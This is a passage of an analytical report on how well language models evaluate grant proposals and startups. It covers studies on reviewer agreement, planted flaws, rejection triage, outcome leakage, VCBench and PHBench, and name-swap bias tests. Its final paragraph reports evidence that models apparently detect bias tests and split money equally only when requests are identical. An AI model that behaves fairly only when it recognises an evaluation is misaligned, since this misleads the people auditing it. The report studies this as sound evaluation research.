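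### Summaries and full texts

An earlier test raises doubts about what the models respond to. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, by Ulf Sandström and Thelwall, used 142 applications from 1994 for medical research fellowships in Sweden. A famous 1997 study of sexism in peer review had already used these applications, which are public under Swedish law. Sandström and Thelwall scanned the printed forms, corrected the text by hand, used Gemma to translate those written in Swedish into English, and removed personal details. They then ran each model five times per proposal.

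Gemma 3 27B again did best. Its correlation with the experts' average was 0.33 when it read only the title and summary and 0.24 when it read the full text. Two other models also did better with less text, and two did about equally well either way. With so few proposals, the differences could easily be due to chance, and Sandström and Thelwall do not consider either input better overall.

Even a tie is strange, because the full text contains most of what a reviewer would need to judge the methods. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" rather than meaningful evaluations. They mention a possible explanation from work on journal articles: models recognise topics and methods that experts in a field tend to value. This could produce a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 without any assessment of whether the particular study would work.

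Agreement was also higher among the models than between the models and the experts, averaging 0.34 against 0.22. The models seem to share some preferences that the experts lack, so a funder would gain less than it might expect from averaging several models' answers.

For a human benchmark, Sandström and Thelwall used 26 proposals that went to two expert panels. The panels' scores correlated at 0.62, nearly twice the best model's correlation, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.81. The panels had the advantage of knowing who the applicants were, which matters for a fellowship and probably more so in a small research community.

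### Comparing proposals in pairs

The most favourable results come from systems that compare proposals with each other instead of scoring them one at a time. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, where scientists apply for time on instruments that study materials with neutron beams. The study took proposals for three instruments over 20 application rounds and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better one in every possible pair.

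Comparing every pair of *n* proposals takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 780 for a round with 40 proposals. The researchers turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, each proposal has a strength *s*, and proposal *i* beats proposal *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). A proposal with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. An algorithm finds the strengths that best fit the results.

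The correlation between the model's rankings and the human ones ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the round and the instrument, and was typically about 0.6. The way Ding and colleagues handled ties inflates these figures, which look far better than the British result. The researchers broke ties in the reviewers' ranking by the model's score, and ties in the model's ranking by the reviewers' score. If the reviewers had given every proposal the same score, this rule would have produced perfect agreement. Each proposal had at most three reviews, so ties may have been common.

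The same caution applies to the paper's claim that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 after removing the 10% of proposals on which the rankings differ most. Removing the worst disagreements will improve almost any correlation. A funder can't remove these proposals in practice, and some may be ones that the model would wrongly reject.

Even so, tie-breaking is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The neutron proposals were only two pages long and competed for the same instrument, and the model received them in full. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a commercial model, and pairwise comparison may work better than scoring. The study does not separate these explanations.

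Ding and colleagues also checked both rankings against publications, using proposals that had won time on an instrument. They calculated an index that would be about 0.5 if a proposal's rank was unrelated to the number of papers it led to, and higher if better-ranked proposals led to more. The model scored 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47 on one instrument, and 0.54 and 0.51 on another. The scores support their conclusion that the model was no worse than people at finding productive proposals, but neither did much better than chance.

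The cost difference is more convincing. Ding and colleagues estimate that a human review costs about $55, assuming it takes an hour, and that a single comparison by the model costs less than half a cent. Ranking 70 proposals takes 2,415 comparisons, which cost about $11 in total. One human review of each proposal would cost about $3,800.

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, ran a similar tournament on its own applicants. According to its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, separate AI agents first wrote background analyses of each proposal, and another agent then compared proposals in pairs more than a thousand times. Ranking the whole pool took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual first round. On more than 200 applications from the previous four years, the system was as good as the funder's generalist reviewers at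 identifying the proposals that eventually won funding.

The test favoured the human generalist reviewers, because a proposal could usually win only if they had shortlisted it. But it may also have been too easy for the agents, which gather background material and could have found news that a project had already won. Stanford Impact Labs gives no figures for how closely the two sets of choices matched, and it still has people review every proposal.

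### Planted flaws

A model can agree with reviewers without detecting the strengths and weaknesses that shaped their opinions. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested this by adding flaws to real proposals and checking whether a model identified them. They used six computer science proposals to EPSRC from a single university and devised 42 kinds of flaw. These included inflating the budget, shortening the timetable, removing a key team member, replacing the project's partners with irrelevant ones, and deleting the explanations of acronyms.

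The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, as the reviewer and set it up in three ways. In the simplest, it read the whole proposal at once. In the second, it reviewed groups of related sections separately. In the third, it simulated a panel by writing five reviews from different points of view, such as a cost analyst's and a methodological sceptic's, then ranking and combining them. Three other language models decided by majority vote whether each review had criticised the planted flaw. Two of the three agreed perfectly with a human checker on a sample of 50.

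Overall, the reviews detected 21.2% of the flaws, counting a partial match as half. The table shows the share identified clearly, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Type of flaw | Whole proposal at once | Section by section | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
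| Competency of the team | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All flaws | 15% | 28% | 14% |

The model was best at detecting poor fit with the funding call, but the researchers had created these flaws by altering the call rather than the proposal. They suspect that the model had learned in training what such calls normally look like. It did worst on clarity, where it almost never detected flaws except when it worked section by section, and it missed every problem with an acronym in all three set-ups. Language models are good at working out what an unclear passage probably means, which is useful for most tasks but not for pointing out that the passage is unclear. Experienced reviewers who read parts of the original proposals for the same study did complain about unexplained acronyms.

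Reading proposals section by section clearly helped in finding the planted flaws. It also gave more consistent scores, with about half of the variation reflecting real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single reading and 11% for the simulated panel. Some of its advantage in finding flaws may come from criticising more, which would catch more of them by chance. Of its comments, 48% were negative, against 22% for the panel, and it gave scores about 1.2 points lower. The panel used much more computing power than the single reading and was no better.

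Thorne and colleagues also asked people who had reviewed for EPSRC to judge individual comments. They mostly considered the model's comments valid, but agreed with its praise more than its criticism. This gap was much smaller for comments by human reviewers. The result counts against using the model for triage, which depends on the criticism being right.

These results come from six proposals and one small model, and a larger model might well catch more flaws. The flaws also varied in how much they would matter to a real reviewer, so a model that ignored a missing acronym might still score the proposal sensibly.

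### Newer and larger models

The British, Swedish and planted-flaw tests used small models because funders and universities wanted to keep confidential proposals on their own systems. The best models of 2026 are far more capable, but the limited evidence on them does not show that the problem has gone away.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested leading models on AI safety research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only 92 pairs of proposals, in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so the choices should have been fairly easy.

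The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so most are hard to tell apart from guessing or from one another.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions, which is the kind of comparison a grant competition usually involves. When both proposals addressed the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the human researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per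 proposal, and that Fable 5 did little work before answering. Both might do better with more effort. A single model also wrote all the proposals, so they may have differed less than real applications do.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic disagreement between human and AI reviewers. For each of eight physics projects, one researcher and three AI systems wrote a one-page plan. Four human reviewers preferred the researcher's plan to the average AI plan in five of the eight projects. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 preferred the AI plans in all eight, by about a point on a five-point scale. The human reviewers often disagreed among themselves, and eight projects is a small sample. But if a funder receives some proposals written by humans and some by AI, a preference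 this strong could affect the ranking more than any difference in scientific merit.

### From ranking to rejecting

Yusuf and colleagues think that scores like theirs might help funders identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. A funder that received 1,000 proposals and rejected the 200 that the model scored lowest would want to know how many of the reviewers' top 200 it had rejected.

If the model's scores and the reviewers' average scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.26, a proposal in the reviewers' top fifth has about an 11% chance of falling in the model's bottom fifth. Rejecting a fifth of the proposals at random would remove 20% of the reviewers' top fifth. The 11% figure is a rough illustration, not a finding from any of the studies, and it depends on the assumed distribution as well as the correlation.

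The table adds two human comparisons, using the agreement of 0.24 between British reviewers and assuming that three reviews determine the top fifth.

| Who chooses the 200 to reject | Correlation with the reviewers' average | Losses from the reviewers' top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 22 |
| One other reviewer | 0.34 | 17 |
| Three other reviewers | 0.49 | 9 |

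Some of those 22 proposals would have reached the top fifth through lucky reviews. If the reviewers' errors are random, the model would reject about 7% of the proposals that a very large group of reviewers would put in the top fifth, instead of 11%. The losses grow quickly as the cut gets larger. The AI system in the CRANE cybersecurity call rejected the bottom half of its ranking. If it ranked proposals as well as Gemma did, that cut would remove about 35% of the reviewers' top fifth.

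A model could be almost as good as a single reviewer and still be a poor choice to reject proposals on its own, because a single reviewer would be a poor choice too. Different reviewers' mistakes can partly cancel out, and a harsh reviewer affects only the few proposals they read. But a model that undervalues a certain kind of project will do so for every applicant.

Replacing one of several reviewers with the model is easier to defend. On the same assumptions, the average of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.70 with the view of a very large group. Two reviewers and the model would reach about 0.66, compared with 0.62 for two reviewers alone. The model would therefore recover about half of the correlation lost by dropping a reviewer, if its errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors. The British team plans to simulate such arrangements with real scores, according to the University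 of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*.

Assuming a normal distribution could make triage look worse than it is, because it implies that the model is about equally informative at all levels of quality. Human reviewers seem to recognise weak proposals more easily than strong ones. If models do too, fewer good proposals would end up in the bottom fifth.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A committee had selected 323 of them for expert review. The model read each proposal's objectives and decided whether they fitted the programme's themes. It kept 148 of the 323 and rejected the other 175, a recall of 46%.

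The researchers compared the model with a much simpler method that searched for keywords from a hand-made list for the programme. This method kept 255 of the 323, a recall of 79%. It let through more proposals in total, 370 against the model's 244, which would raise its recall even if it were no better at selecting them. But its precision was also higher, at 69% against 61%, so it was better at selecting proposals.

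This test is too narrow to establish that keywords beat language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model, and they deliberately made it strict, with extra rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. A more lenient prompt might have let through many of the 175. The model was also judging whether proposals suited the programme, not how good the science was. The test does show that a funder can set up a plausible-looking screen that rejects more than half of the proposals its own committee wants, and that the funder would not find out unless the committee also reviewed the rejects.

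That is a strong argument for keeping people involved in rejections, as "la Caixa" does and UKRI plans to do. A funder could also limit the damage by rejecting only the lowest-ranked 5% or 10% of proposals, though this would save less work.

Sandström and Thelwall suggest letting a model break ties between proposals that reviewers rate about equally, and Yusuf and colleagues mention using one instead of a lottery. The 57% accuracy figure, which would beat a lottery, comes from comparing all kinds of proposals, including pairs in which one was clearly better. Among shortlisted proposals, where ties matter most, the British model's correlation with the panel's average score was only 0.17. A model might also favour the same kind of applicant every time, which a lottery would not do.

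## How well language models pick startups

Studies of language models in venture capital measure three abilities that are easy to confuse: predicting which companies investors will back, predicting which companies will raise more money or still exist in a few years, and finding the very few that become worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model can be good at predicting which startups will raise money and poor at predicting which will succeed. A persuasive founder might raise three rounds of funding and then go bankrupt. A model that predicted all three rounds would score well on fundraising, but investors who relied on it would lose money. Finding large successes matters most to a venture fund, but this ability is also the hardest to test because such successes are rare and take about a decade to appear.

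### Predicting what investors will choose

*Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (Katcharovski and Maxwell, 2025) used 600 pitches from *Shark Tank*, an American television show on which founders ask investors for money. OpenAI's GPT models read the transcripts and graded each pitch on eight factors, including market size, barriers to entry and the founders' experience. Conventional statistical models used some of those grades, along with the amount requested and the share of the company offered, to predict whether the founders got a deal. The best version correctly predicted the outcome of 51 of the 60 pitches in the test set, or 85%.

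About 66% of all the pitches ended in a deal, so a program that always answered "deal" would probably have got about 40 of the 60 test pitches right. With so few test pitches, the 95% confidence interval for the 85% accuracy runs from about 74% to 92%. The 85% is also the best result from many combinations of models and factors, so it is probably somewhat too high. Two versions that used all eight factors scored 75% and 78%.

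Katcharovski and Maxwell also asked GPT-4 for a decision without giving it the eight factors. It was right on 18 of 31 pitches, or 58%. Of the 31 pitches, 18 had ended in a deal, so always answering "deal" would have scored the same. With the factors, the system got 24 right. The factors seem to help, although the evidence is a difference of six pitches. Maxwell developed the eight-factor method, so he has an interest in the result.

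The study does not show that the system can pick good investments. If the show's investors are too easily impressed by confident founders, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will reproduce the mistake. The producers also choose who appears and edit what viewers see. Katcharovski and Maxwell cite an older study that followed 561 ventures and found that the method predicted success with 80.9% accuracy, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the ventures succeeded.

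The same problem affects any test that compares a model's judgments with those of experts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's ratings of startup pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with venture capitalists' ratings, and points out that such agreement could come from shared biases.

### Fundraising, survival and training-data leakage

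Comparing predictions with what later happened to the companies avoids relying on investors' opinions, but the models' training data may already include those companies. In preregistered experiments, Kleinert and colleagues gave several language models 171 past pitches and compared the models' answers with the money each venture raised, whether it survived after its campaign, and the judgements of human investors. The models' answers matched the fundraising outcomes well. The models also appeared to predict survival, but largely because some of the ventures were in their training data.

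Training-data leakage can make a language model look better at picking startups than it is. Suppose a company pitches to investors in 2019 and shuts down in 2022. News sites and former employees write about the closure, and a developer includes some of those pages in the training text for a model released in 2025. A researcher then gives the model the 2019 pitch and asks whether the company will survive. The model outputs "no", and the researcher counts a correct prediction. An investor in 2019 could not have read about the closure, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would judge a new company.

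Training data about a startup's closure can affect a model's prediction even if the model doesn't name the company or mention the closure. A product name or an unusual combination of details in the startup's description may be enough to raise the model's estimate of the chance of failure. Telling the model to ignore this information therefore doesn't reliably prevent the problem, and the model's explanation may not reveal it.

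Kleinert and colleagues also varied the information the models received. Scientific, contextual and social information could improve the evaluations but could also make the models rely too heavily on an initial figure or follow other people's opinions.

#### Leakage through web searches

A model that searches the web can retrieve a company's outcome even if its training data ended before that outcome. Tang and Carson examined this risk when they tested DealsFlow on 142 investments that Sapphire had made at least three years earlier. They compared each score with the money already received plus the fund's current valuation of its holding, divided by what the fund paid. The rank correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.27 for a simple regression on sector, stage and the size of the fund's first cheque.

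DealsFlow's searches had no date limit, and the company register supplied current records, which could show that a company had since dissolved. Its model, GPT-6 Luna, was trained on data up to May 2026, after most of the outcomes were known. DealsFlow found outside support for 64% of the factual categories in investments that had more than doubled in value, compared with 38% in those that the fund had written off. This gap could come from hindsight, because successful companies get more press coverage, or from real early progress.

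When Tang and Carson ranked the investments only by how much outside support DealsFlow found, the correlation was 0.22, so the amount of support does not account for the whole result. But the model had read the same undated pages when it scored the companies, so hindsight may have affected those scores too. The study cannot show how much of the 0.45 correlation would remain if the model had only the information available at the time.

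Company age can also make a model look better than it is. Sapphire had not yet written off any of the 73 investments it had made in the previous two years, so a model that favoured recent investments would have seemed good at avoiding failures. The main test therefore left those 73 out. The fund had chosen all 142 companies itself, so the test could not show how many good applicants DealsFlow would have rejected.

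#### How to reduce leakage

Researchers can remove names, dates and other identifying details from the pitches to make it harder for a model to recognize the startups. But this may also remove information that an investor would use, such as where a founder used to work. Researchers can instead use an older model whose training data ended before the startups succeeded or failed.

*The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) uses an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, for its main results because the training data of newer models might cover the test companies. Newer models scored higher, but some of the improvement could come from this overlap. The main results are therefore less useful to a fund choosing among current models.

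Invented companies also prevent leakage, since no model can have read about them, but they have no real outcomes to predict. Csaszar and colleagues list Doshi and others (2025) among the studies that deal with leakage by using either invented data or events that happened after the models were trained. The cleanest method is to record predictions before anyone knows the outcome.

### A test on live crowdfunding projects

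Csaszar and colleagues ran such a test on Kickstarter, a website where people help fund new products, usually in return for getting the product later. They chose 30 US technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. GPT-5 summarized each project anonymously in about 500 words, leaving out how much money the project had raised.

Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. The number of wins across these 870 comparisons determined each project's rank. A group of 346 managers collectively made the same comparisons, while three investors with MBA training each ranked all the projects on paper, on camera and without AI. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

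They also measured how much of the available money each ranking would have captured, which is the total raised by an evaluator's top five projects divided by the total for the five that raised the most.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation with money raised | Share of top-five money captured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 85% |
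| Weakest investor | 0.04 | under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 19% |

The managers ranked the projects badly overall but put the most successful ones near the top. A venture fund would prefer their ranking to the best investor's, because the order of the weaker projects has little effect on returns. However, the share captured depends heavily on whether the picks include the most successful project, which raised $481,926, about 41% of the top-five total.

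There is good evidence that models can predict crowdfunding totals without having seen the answers, but weaker evidence that they beat expert investors. The three investors were MBA students or recent graduates, and Gemini's lead over the best of them could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, so some of its lead may be luck. A second round tested only models, on 26 projects. Their correlations were somewhat lower, though Gemini and the GPT-5 models remained among the strongest.

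Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, below the 0.74 for Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn that adding a human judgement to a better machine judgement can make the result worse. That may be true for short, standardised summaries, but an investor who meets the founders has information that these evaluators lacked.

Kickstarter backers are also mostly customers who want a product. A campaign lasts only weeks, which makes a live test practical. Testing predictions of large startup successes in the same way would take eight to 12 years, and by then nobody would be using the models tested.

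### Finding rare large successes

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the long wait for results by using old companies and hiding who founded them. It contains 9,000 profiles of founders, mostly of US companies started between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's education, jobs and any earlier companies they sold or listed on a stock market. It includes nothing from after the new company's founding, and little about the company beyond its industry.

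A founder counts as successful if their company was sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. 9% of founders, or 810, meet this definition. A founder counts as unsuccessful if their company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start but had no sale, stock-market listing or substantial further funding within eight years.

In the benchmark, models have to separate huge successes from clear failures. It leaves out the many companies in between, such as one that sold for $100 million, so it is easier than an investor's real task.

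#### Hiding the founders' identities

Chen and colleagues removed all dates and the names of people, companies and places from the founders' records. They replaced each university's name with its position in a world ranking, gave job lengths as broad ranges, and reduced 314 industry labels to 61. They then asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, identified 77% from the original records but only 15% from the final profiles. For DeepSeek-R1, without web search, the share fell from 17% to 1.3%.

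When Chen and colleagues hid little more than the founder's name, OpenAI's o3 found 20.6% of the successes. With the anonymised profiles, it found 7.0%, and GPT-4o's precision fell from 45.8% to 29.1%. The loss of useful details, such as the names of previous employers, might explain some of the decline, but the researchers suspect the main cause was that the models could no longer recognise the founders.

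#### The F0.5 score

VCBench ranks models by their F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The F0.5 score gives more weight to precision than to recall. Its formula is 1.25*S* / (1.25*S* + *W* + 0.25*M*), where *S* is the number of successes the model picks, *W* the number of wrong picks and *M* the number of successes it misses. One wrong pick therefore lowers the score as much as four missed successes.

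Chen and colleagues chose this score because they think wrong picks cost investors more than missed successes. Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) also use it in *PHBench*, arguing that wrong picks waste analysts' time, while a firm may hear about a missed company some other way. That makes sense for a tool that suggests extra companies to look at, but much less for one that rejects applicants, because a venture fund depends heavily on its few best companies.

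#### A worked example

According to Chen and colleagues, about 1.9% of early-stage companies succeed by their definition, a rate they call the market index.

Suppose 19 startups in a pool will succeed. A narrow screen picks 26 startups, including three of the 19. Its precision is 11.5%, six times the baseline, but it misses 16 successes. A broader screen picks 160 startups and misses only seven successes, but because 12 of its picks succeed, its precision is 7.5%, about four times the baseline.

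The narrow screen has the higher F0.5 score, 0.12 against 0.09. But if one of the 19 companies were to provide most of the fund's returns, and each screen were equally likely to include any of the 19, the narrow screen would have a 16% chance of including that company and the broader screen a 63% chance. A fund whose analysts had time to study 160 companies should choose the broader screen.

#### Results

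The table gives the VCBench results for seven of the nine models. The last two columns show estimated results for each model on 1,000 startups, 19 of them successful, assuming that it recognised successes and failures at the same rates as in the benchmark.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Startups picked per 1,000 | Successes found out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 0.251 | 41 | 3.1 |
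| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 0.221 | 15 | 1.6 |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 0.209 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 0.201 | 287 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.162 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 0.151 | 478 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.118 | 3 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek-V3's precision was more than six times the benchmark's 9% success rate, but it found only about 24 of the 810 successes. In one of the six parts of the data, it picked no one.

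Gemini 2.5 Flash would be more useful for a first screen, despite its low F0.5 score. It would remove about half of the 1,000 startups, including about six of the 19 successes, while removing half at random would lose about ten. Still, few funds would be happy to lose a third of the successes before anyone had looked at them.

Much of the difference between models comes from how readily they predict success. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another dataset. A plain language model rejected almost everything and found seven of 96 successes, with one wrong pick, while a larger system with a tuned cut-off found 62, with 37 wrong picks. A fund would do better to ask a model for scores and set its own cut-off than to rely on the model's yes-or-no answers.

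#### The comparison with human investors

Chen and colleagues compare the models with Y Combinator, a programme that invests in very young companies, and with leading venture firms. Y Combinator's precision is 3.2%, 1.7 times the market index, and the leading firms' is 5.6%, 2.9 times the index. GPT-4o's precision on VCBench is 3.2 times the benchmark's success rate, which the researchers present as better than the leading firms' result.

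The two multiples start from different success rates, 1.9% in the market and 9% in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying the investors' precision by the same factor as the success rate, although they warn that precision does not change in proportion. If *b* is the success rate, *r* the share of successes that a screen picks and *f* the share of failures that it picks by mistake, then:

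precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

At a 9% success rate, the benchmark's proportional scaling gives the leading firms a precision of about 26.5%, while the formula gives about 23%. The formula also converts GPT-4o's precision of 29.1% at that success rate to about 7.4% at a success rate of 1.9%, or 3.9 times the baseline. The benchmark's scaling therefore makes GPT-4o look slightly worse relative to the investors than it should.

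Other differences between VCBench and real investing matter more. The formula assumes that a model would wrongly pick real-world failures no more often than those in VCBench, but the benchmark leaves out the moderately successful companies that are easiest to mistake for big winners. Including them would probably lower the models' precision. Investors also choose from the companies they happen to see, compete with other firms for the best ones, and help companies after investing. The benchmark shows that founders' careers contain some useful information, but not that a model would choose better than a leading firm from the same applicants.

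#### The leaderboard and who runs it

As of September 2026, the best score on the VCBench leaderboard was 0.366, according to *From Ideas to Actions*. The score came from Verifiable-RL, a system trained specifically for the task. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still led the general-purpose models with 0.257. Newer models may be no better at this task, or few people may have submitted them.

Most of VCBench's ten authors work at Vela Research, which is connected with the venture firm Vela Partners, and the others are at the University of Oxford. Vela Research also built Verifiable-RL. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) lists Policy Induction and Random Rule Forest next, and VCBench authors helped create both. The organisers score entries on half of the profiles, which they keep private so that outsiders can't train on the answers. But the people who control the private data also made the leading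 systems, so an independent test would be more convincing.

#### What the models may be using

Yagiz Ihlamur (not Yigit Ihlamur, who co-wrote VCBench) tried a much simpler approach to the benchmark. His first rule predicted success for any founder who had previously sold a company or taken one public. On a sample of 900 profiles, this rule alone scored 0.289, close to the 0.303 of his full model, which used 28 features of the founder's career.

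The rule was probably lucky in that sample. In the other 3,600 public profiles, it picked 106 founders and 24.5% of those picks were correct, giving an F0.5 score of only about 0.17. Across all 4,500 profiles, its score would be about 0.20, lower than GPT-4o's. Previous exits explain only part of what a model can learn from these profiles.

On the private profiles, the full model scored 0.281, higher than GPT-4o, and found 73 of 405 successes. Ihlamur then used a language model, Claude Haiku, to extract further features from the written versions of the profiles. These added nothing, because the benchmark's creators had generated the text from the same records his model used. He concludes that there is little more to find in the data, although Verifiable-RL's higher score suggests he had not reached the limit.

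About 84% of the successful founders in one 900-profile sample had no previous exit, and the model tested struggled to tell them from founders who failed. A fund that relied on such a model would tend to favour people who had already succeeded. Systems trained on past winners have the same problem.

#### A result that looks too good

*From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025), also from Oxford and Vela Research, reports far better results on a similar set of founders. The system uses a language model to turn information about founders and companies into features for conventional prediction models. On 2,166 cases not used in training, its precision was 10.3 times the baseline and it found 36% of the successes.

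The system first estimated how much money each company would raise, with an average error below 4%. An investor could not forecast a young company's total funding that accurately from its description and its founder's background. The researchers may have measured the error on a compressed scale. The model may also have had information from after each company's founding, since the paper describes no step for hiding the companies' identities.

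The definition of failure also makes the funding estimate unusually helpful. Every failure in the data had raised $4 million or less, while the successes had raised over $500 million or reached a valuation above that amount. A rough estimate of how much a company had raised would therefore nearly be enough to classify it correctly.

### A test with a realistic success rate

PHBench avoids the artificially high success rate. Ihlamur and colleagues collected 67,292 launches from Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. The task is to predict which companies raised a Series A, usually a startup's first large round from venture firms, within 18 months. Only 528 launches, or 0.78%, led to one. Ihlamur's two co-authors, both at Oxford, also worked on VCBench.

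Three Gemini models received only numbers, such as votes, comments and rankings. The researchers measured average precision, which is higher when the successes appear nearer the top of a ranking. A random order would score about 0.008. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the three, at 0.034, but logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.044. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the three, scored only 0.023.

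This is a hard test for language models because it removes the text, which they are good at reading. They might do better with product names and descriptions, but they might also recognise companies that later became well known. Even the numbers contained some leakage, because the researchers collected founders' follower counts in 2026. The count for someone who launched a product in 2019 therefore included followers gained over the next seven years.

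The best system in PHBench, chosen from 144 experiments, combined several conventional models. Its F0.5 score was 0.284 on the data used to choose it but 0.097 on new data. A fund should therefore ask a vendor for results on companies that were not used to choose the system, preferably from different years. On Product Hunt, 1.29% of launches in 2020 led to a Series A within 18 months, compared with 0.50% in 2022, so a cut-off that worked during a boom could let through far too many companies afterwards.

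## Bias by gender, race, institution and country

Reviewers and investors sometimes treat applicants differently because of who they are, and a language model trained on human writing could learn to do the same. The evidence on human bias is inconsistent, so it is hard to predict which biases a model would learn.

### Bias among human reviewers and investors

The best-known study of bias in grant review is by Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold (1997), who obtained reviewers' scores for 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. They measured each applicant's productivity from the number of papers and the standing of the journals, then compared it with the score for scientific competence. A woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same competence score. Applicants with ties to a committee member also did better than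 their publications would predict. The competition was the same one that supplied the Swedish applications in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*

Sandström and Hällsten (2008) repeated the analysis on later applications to the same council and found that women scored about 10% higher than comparable men. Applicants with ties to a reviewer still had an advantage, of about 15%. The results for women may differ because reviewers changed their behaviour after the first study, or because the second study measured publications differently. Both studies compared different people, so reviewers may have noticed differences between applicants that the studies didn't measure.

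Experiments on investors avoid this problem by using fictitious founders. For *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev sent 80,000 emails about 50 fictitious startups to more than 28,000 investors and chose the founder's name at random. Founders with female names got about 9% more interested replies than those with male names, and founders with Asian names got about 6% more than those with White names.

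Other studies found a preference for men instead. Brooks and colleagues (2014) played people the same pitches with a male or a female narrator, and 68% chose to fund the venture with the male voice. Ewens and Townsend (2020) studied AngelList, a website where startups look for investors, and found that male investors showed less interest in female founders than in similar male founders.

These results may all be right, because they concern different people and different stages. Answering an email takes an investor little effort. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Strebulaev suggests that bias against women may appear after first contact, perhaps in meetings. Kanze and colleagues (2018) found that investors tended to ask male founders about possible gains and female founders about possible losses. Cold emails are also an unusual way to raise venture money, so the experiment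 may mostly show how investors treat founders without a better introduction.

Gornall and Strebulaev found no discrimination against women or Asian founders in the screening of incoming pitches, which is the stage that a screening model takes over. Even a perfectly fair model might therefore do little to reduce the bias that founders face later.

### The name-swap test

Researchers usually check a model for bias with a name-swap test. They give it the same application under different names, chosen to suggest a gender or race, and compare the results. The method comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with invented résumés and found that those with White-sounding names got about 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names.

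Testing for bias by changing only the name on a résumé works well with language models. An employer would notice receiving the same résumé 50 times, but a model that keeps no memory between requests can score it 50 times without access to the earlier copies. A consistent difference in scores must come from the name, since nothing else changes.

If a model scores an application differently when only the applicant's name is changed, the difference need not come from race or gender alone. A name can also suggest social class, age or nationality, and the model may not associate it with the group the researchers intended. This test also leaves the rest of the application unchanged, so it can't detect bias based on the applicant's school or career history.

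Models may also detect that they are being tested for bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests were identical except for names suggesting different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests differed, with names rotated so that each group made each kind of request equally often, equal splits fell to 2% and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

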